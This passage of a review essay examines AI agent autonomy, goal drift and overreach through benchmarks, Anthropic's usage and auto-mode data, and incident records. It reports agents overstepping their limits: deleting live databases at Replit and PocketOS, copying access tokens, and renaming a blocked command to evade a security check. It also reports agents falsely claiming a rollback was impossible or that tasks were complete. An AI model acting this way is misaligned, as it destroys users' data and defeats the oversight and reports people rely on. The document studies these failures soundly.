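A test that compares an agent's actions with its first plan could count sensible changes as drift. In the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan completely at the start of large projects but only 91.4% of the time in the last quarter. All of its work still served the user's goal, and most of the work outside the plan covered additions that someone had approved after the agent wrote the plan.

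*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes giving up a lower goal to protect a higher one from goal shift, which is a gradual change in the priorities themselves. In its example, a tourist runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport. She can take another route, book a later flight, or even cancel the trip if the weather at her destination is dangerous. Each of these changes protects a higher goal. If she refused to change anything, she could miss the flight and lose the whole holiday.

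By this standard, an assistant that moves Marta to the 7:35 because of the track works is revising her goal for her benefit, since the change protects her meeting. It would be drifting if handling many requests for cheap trains gradually led it to favor them over punctual ones. Whether the assistant has permission is a separate question, since it could make the first change without it.

To apply the standard, a tester has to know the delegator's higher goal, and most drift experiments do not supply one. The fund's manager receives a goal about emissions or profit, but no explanation of why the fund wants it. Menon and colleagues' second simulation is even harder to interpret. An agent in an emergency room has instructions to see insured patients first, while critically ill patients who are still waiting have a 20% chance of dying at each step. If the agent moves a dying, uninsured patient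 to the front, its drift score rises, even though few people would want it to follow its instructions in that case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which reviews methods for testing agents, finds no standard criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from drift.

### When following the request makes the result worse

Agents that follow what the user says too closely can also do badly. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user, such as naming the wrong file as the source of a bug. The task stayed the same, and the agent was free to ignore the suggestion.

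Performance fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest fall, from a 67.4% success rate to 36.0% on command-line tasks, a relative loss of 46.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant, with relative losses of 6% to 16%. In customer-service tasks, agents did even worse when the simulated customer demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution. A general instruction to watch out for misguided suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

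The agents in this test were already free to reject a suggestion about how to fix a bug, because that is a choice of means, but they lacked the judgment or readiness to do so. Wu and colleagues also used the correct answer to design nearly all of their suggestions to be plausible but wrong. Real users are often right about their own work, so an agent that learned to distrust them would lose their good advice.

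Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, come closest to testing whether freedom to depart from a request improves the result. In their leading example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so doing exactly what the owner asked would charge customers twice.

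The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 tasks in software and research, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The user's first instruction covers fewer than one of the five on average. In 100 real coding sessions that its creators analyzed, 56% of first instructions also left out something that later proved necessary, and an agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project.

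The same models worked on these tasks under two sets of instructions. One set told the agent to treat the request as complete and infer nothing beyond it. The other told it to treat the request as evidence, investigate the project, ask when necessary, and decide for itself what to deliver. Changing only the instructions, from the first set to the second, raised scores by 16 to 34 percentage points, equivalent to meeting about 0.8 to 1.7 more of the five requirements.

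Even with this freedom, the share of tasks in which eight leading models met all five requirements was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the user supplied the full list. The agents often fixed the problem the user had reported but missed the general rule behind it, or never opened the record that would have revealed the rule. In Stella and colleagues' simulation, too, the value of meta-level autonomy depended on the competence of the agents that had it.

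Liu and colleagues' comparison still does not isolate the effect of permission to revise a goal, because their second set of instructions grants discretion but also urges the agent to investigate and lets it ask questions. Any of these could have produced the gain. Most of the improvement probably came from adding to the request, which is closer to overhelp than to replacing the goal. In every task, the request was incomplete and the project contained the answer, so looking beyond the request was always the right approach. The score counts requirements met and does not penalize unauthorized actions.

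None of these tests compares runs that differ only in whether the agent may change the goal. Such a test would also need sound requests, including odd-looking ones that the user really means, because the permission can do harm when a request is sound. Suppose that an assistant with the permission rescued 30 of every 100 flawed requests and spoiled 5 of every 100 sound ones. If a rescue does as much good as a spoiled request does harm, the permission is worth granting when more than one request in seven is flawed. If a spoiled request does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to one in three. TiGanEval provides some evidence about the rescues, and the benchmarks of overreach provide some about the damage, but they use different tasks, so nobody can yet combine the two figures for a single agent.

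## Records and incidents from agents in use

Records of agents in use involve people who could lose real work or miss real meetings when an agent overstepped, which doesn't happen in a benchmark. These records are mostly usage figures that developers collect and accounts of individual failures, often from the people affected. Electric Elves, a set of office assistants from 2000, produced both kinds of record.

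### Office assistants that cancelled the wrong meetings

Scerri and colleagues built a software assistant called Friday, which ran day and night from June to December 2000 for each of about ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California. Friday tracked its user's location and made four kinds of decision: whether the user would reach a meeting on time, whether the user would take on an open role such as giving a talk, when to close the bidding for that role, and what, if anything, to order for lunch.

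The first version learned from examples. At each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. Once it had asked, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided alone.

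This worked better until the assistants went into continuous use, when they made several serious errors.

| What Friday did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Cancelled a user's meeting with the division director | It had overgeneralized from its training examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit expired, so it had to choose |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else |
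| Volunteered a user for a talk he didn't want to give | It had overgeneralized from a few examples, and the time limit expired |

The two cancellations changed the users' goals, since the users had wanted those meetings to happen. The 50 delays kept the goal, and each was reasonable by itself, a kind of sequence that Armesto and Kolb's extra condition should catch. In the second and fourth cases, Friday was right that it needed help, but the time limit made asking ineffective as a safeguard because Friday acted without help after five minutes with no answer.

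Scerri and colleagues replaced the learned rules with their transfer-of-control strategies. These put a large penalty on mistaken cancellations, so Friday asked before cancelling a meeting. Another penalty effectively stopped it from postponing the same meeting a fourth time.

Over the seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the four errors in the table, and that its remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. Group members ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop talked about marketing to computers. They sent very few emails about delays.

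The redesign therefore made the assistants safer while leaving them many decisions. However, the researchers were studying their own system in their own group, with no comparison group without assistants. They also don't report how many of Friday's decisions were correct, so the large share of delays it made alone shows only how much it used its freedom. Some users adapted to their assistants, as the simulated patients did when they stopped asking for puzzles. These users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

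Each user's Friday agent bid for talks by stating whether the user was able and willing to speak. The software chose the speaker in five of seven cases, and in one of those it picked someone whose bid listed him as willing but not able. Scerri and colleagues count this as flexibility, but they don't report how the talk went.

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues recall in *Electric Elves* (2008) that they set out to study coordination among programs but ran into unanticipated problems with adjustable autonomy, privacy and office norms. For example, the agent Friday posted its user's location on a web page, which saved colleagues from searching but made some users feel watched.

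### How much freedom users give coding agents

Recent records cover far more people. Anthropic has published several analyses of how people use Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. The company is reporting on its own product, and a Claude model did most of the classifying because privacy rules kept staff from reading the sessions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

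Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do it by watching and stepping in. This is plausible, although some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, since a user who has turned off approval requests can't click "no" on a bad command and has to interrupt instead. People who use a product 750 times may also have differed from occasional users from the start, so experience may not account for the whole change.

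The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as evidence that its models could already handle more freedom than people gave them. But turn length does not measure whether the work went well. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results are more encouraging, though the product was also improving during that time.

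The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to consult the user. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons why the agent stopped and why users interrupted it.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
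|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
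| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for permission. Most were about how to proceed or what information was missing. In the last row, users were revising their own goals, which an agent has to accommodate however little freedom it has. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and how often it asks questions doesn't show whether it is.

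Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis, examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This division is close to realization autonomy. The agent's 30% share of planning does not measure how often it revised the goal, because planning also includes the choice of approach, and an agent that fills a gap in a request has not changed anything the user asked for.

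The agent also took more actions per request when the user knew the subject well, about 12 for experts and about five for people with little knowledge of it. On similar tasks, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. Knowing the subject probably helps people give clearer instructions and notice when the agent goes wrong. But a Claude model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

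Businesses also build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of almost a million actions by such agents, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Approving almost everything

Approval requests protect users only if users sometimes refuse them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 they accepted 97%, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

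People can have a high approval rate without being careless, since most requests are for routine commands. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

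The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so people with something to lose might be more careful. Still, Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded boss would predict the decline over a session.

People reject plans much more often than single commands. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of them were probably just refining the plan, but people seem to think more about what to do than about one command. Marta would likewise be more likely to notice a wrong date in a one-line summary of her trip than in the ninth of twelve requests to click a button.

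Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to software. In auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so a fixed rule adjusts the agent's autonomy. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other apps.

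Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands used in the study with paid testers. It did worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, missing 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checking model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

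Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than others, but they may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic published all these comparisons in its announcement of the new default, and they supported that change.

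### Overreach in developers' own records

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the problems they found. Lim and Neo summarize what three cards from 2026 report about agents exceeding their authorization. OpenAI describes cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol went too far to keep a task running. In one, a user had asked it only to keep a job alive, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another computer to restart it. Anthropic describes rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions. In one, it renamed a blocked command so that a security check would not recognize it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, reports that the model is too proactive when it meets small problems or unclear requests, and suggests that training on long tasks may be the cause.

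OpenAI and Anthropic found their cases by monitoring use inside their own companies. Anthropic also keeps a log of its agents' misbehavior. In one entry, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, a check failed before a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A third agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode stopped it.

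In nearly all these examples, the agent still pursued what the user had asked for but used a method the user had not authorized. This agrees with the benchmarks, and the examples come from ordinary work rather than constructed scenarios. But the companies decide which cases to publish and outsiders cannot inspect the records, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether such cases are "rare". Gradual goal drift may also be harder for a monitor to notice than a skipped safety check, which would make it look less common than it is.

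### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a venture capital investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose software lets people create programs by describing what they want. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he spent 100 hours on it and wanted a commercial-grade product. This was a very open delegation that left the agent to make most of the technical decisions.

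Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). During the freeze, it deleted the application's live database. According to an entry on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but no technical restriction enforced this, and the agent could still reach the live database while working on a version in development. Its action was plainly out of scope, whatever it was trying to fix, but there is no sign that it had adopted a new goal. Lemkin's screenshots show the agent saying that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation without any record of what led to its action.

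The agent then gave Lemkin false information about the damage. Fortune (2025) reported that it told him a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback that included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. A delegator who supervises by reading an agent's reports needs another way to check the most important ones.

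Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, drew similar lessons and added that a freeze needs controls that an agent cannot bypass. Separating the databases would probably have helped most, because the agent could still have built the application, but a mistake would have destroyed only test data.

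### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It encountered a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

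The agent had no credentials to delete the volume, which held the live database, so it searched for some and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for everything else in his Railway account. The agent used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

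Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its instructions prohibited guessing and destructive commands the user had not requested, although the wording Crane reproduces on destructive commands refers only to Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Any list of forbidden commands will have gaps like this. The request should have been enough to stop the agent, because a task in a test environment cannot reasonably be read as permission to search for other credentials and delete storage with them.

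As in Lemkin's case, the agent chose the wrong means. It was still trying to finish the assigned task and, according to its own later explanation, had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A ban on changing the goal would therefore not have stopped it. Asking Crane first would have prevented the deletion, as long as he read the question properly. So would zero autonomy, because the agent could then only have reported that the credentials didn't work.

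Crane published his account a little over a day after the deletion, when he had restored only a three-month-old backup. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf, reports that the company later recovered the data. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much Railway was at fault. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project, but accepts that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Neither account is neutral, because Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote and Railway had its reputation to protect.

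They agree on the most important technical facts. The token gave access to the whole account, and a deletion requested through Railway's API took effect immediately, although one made on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He argues that written instructions are only advice to a model, so the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. The nine-second deletion strongly supports his argument, regardless of why the agent did it.

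### Agents with almost unlimited permissions

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave six agents wide freedom. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, the open-source program that the Virginia Tech students used, and connected them to email and a chat service. The agents could run any command on their own isolated computers, use any tool, and edit their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks and tried to make them fail.

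In one case, an agent faced a conflict over keeping some information confidential. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. The agent kept its goal of protecting the secret, but it lost a service it needed for other work and may not have protected the secret at all. A tool for deleting a single message, or a requirement to consult the owner before shutting down a service, might have prevented this.

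The agent had technical permission to act as it did, but its owner had not necessarily authorized the action. Someone who gives an assistant control of a computer to manage email does not normally give it permission to make email unusable. When the permissions cover everything, they don't indicate what the owner wants, so the agent has to infer it.

Several agents also reported they had completed a task when the computer's state showed they had not. At Replit, a user nearly lost his data because of one false report. This study suggests that the problem also occurs in other products and models, although it can't show how common it is.

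The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied seldom used the freedom they had for ordinary work. They could schedule tasks for themselves and make steady progress toward a goal, but they usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this. The researchers conclude that the agents could handle well-defined subtasks but could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Without that ability, an agent that adjusts its own autonomy may ask about trivial steps and then take a drastic one unprompted.

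The researchers describe eleven cases of failure from two weeks of deliberate attacks. They also describe attempts that did not work, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the eleven cases show what can go wrong, but not what a typical owner should expect.

### Missing rates and missing comparisons

Incidents alone don't give a failure rate. If one product lost a database once in 10,000 sessions and another once in 10 million, the news reports would look the same. Reporting is also uneven. People post about a deleted database, but few would write about an agent that left an unwanted file behind, and a company may settle a serious loss privately.

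The number of blocked actions is not a reliable measure of how often agents try to overreach, because some blocked actions are harmless. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action. False alarms alone could produce that figure. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

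An incident report also cannot establish what would have happened if the agent had had less freedom. Crane does not say whether he had set his tool to ask before running commands. If it had asked, he might have refused, or he might have approved the deletion, as most of the paid testers approved theirs. Fewer permissions would also have reduced the amount of useful work the agent did over the preceding months, which incident reports leave out. Any time the agent had saved PocketOS was spread over many days and is harder to describe than a deletion that took nine seconds.

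Developers could answer much of this with a randomized trial. When a company changes a default, it could switch a random half of accounts first and compare the harm and the completed work in the two groups. If serious unintended harm occurs in one session in 10,000 and the new setting halves that rate, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 470,000 sessions in each group. That is a large number for a university laboratory, but Anthropic's February analysis of interruptions and questions used 500,000 sessions.
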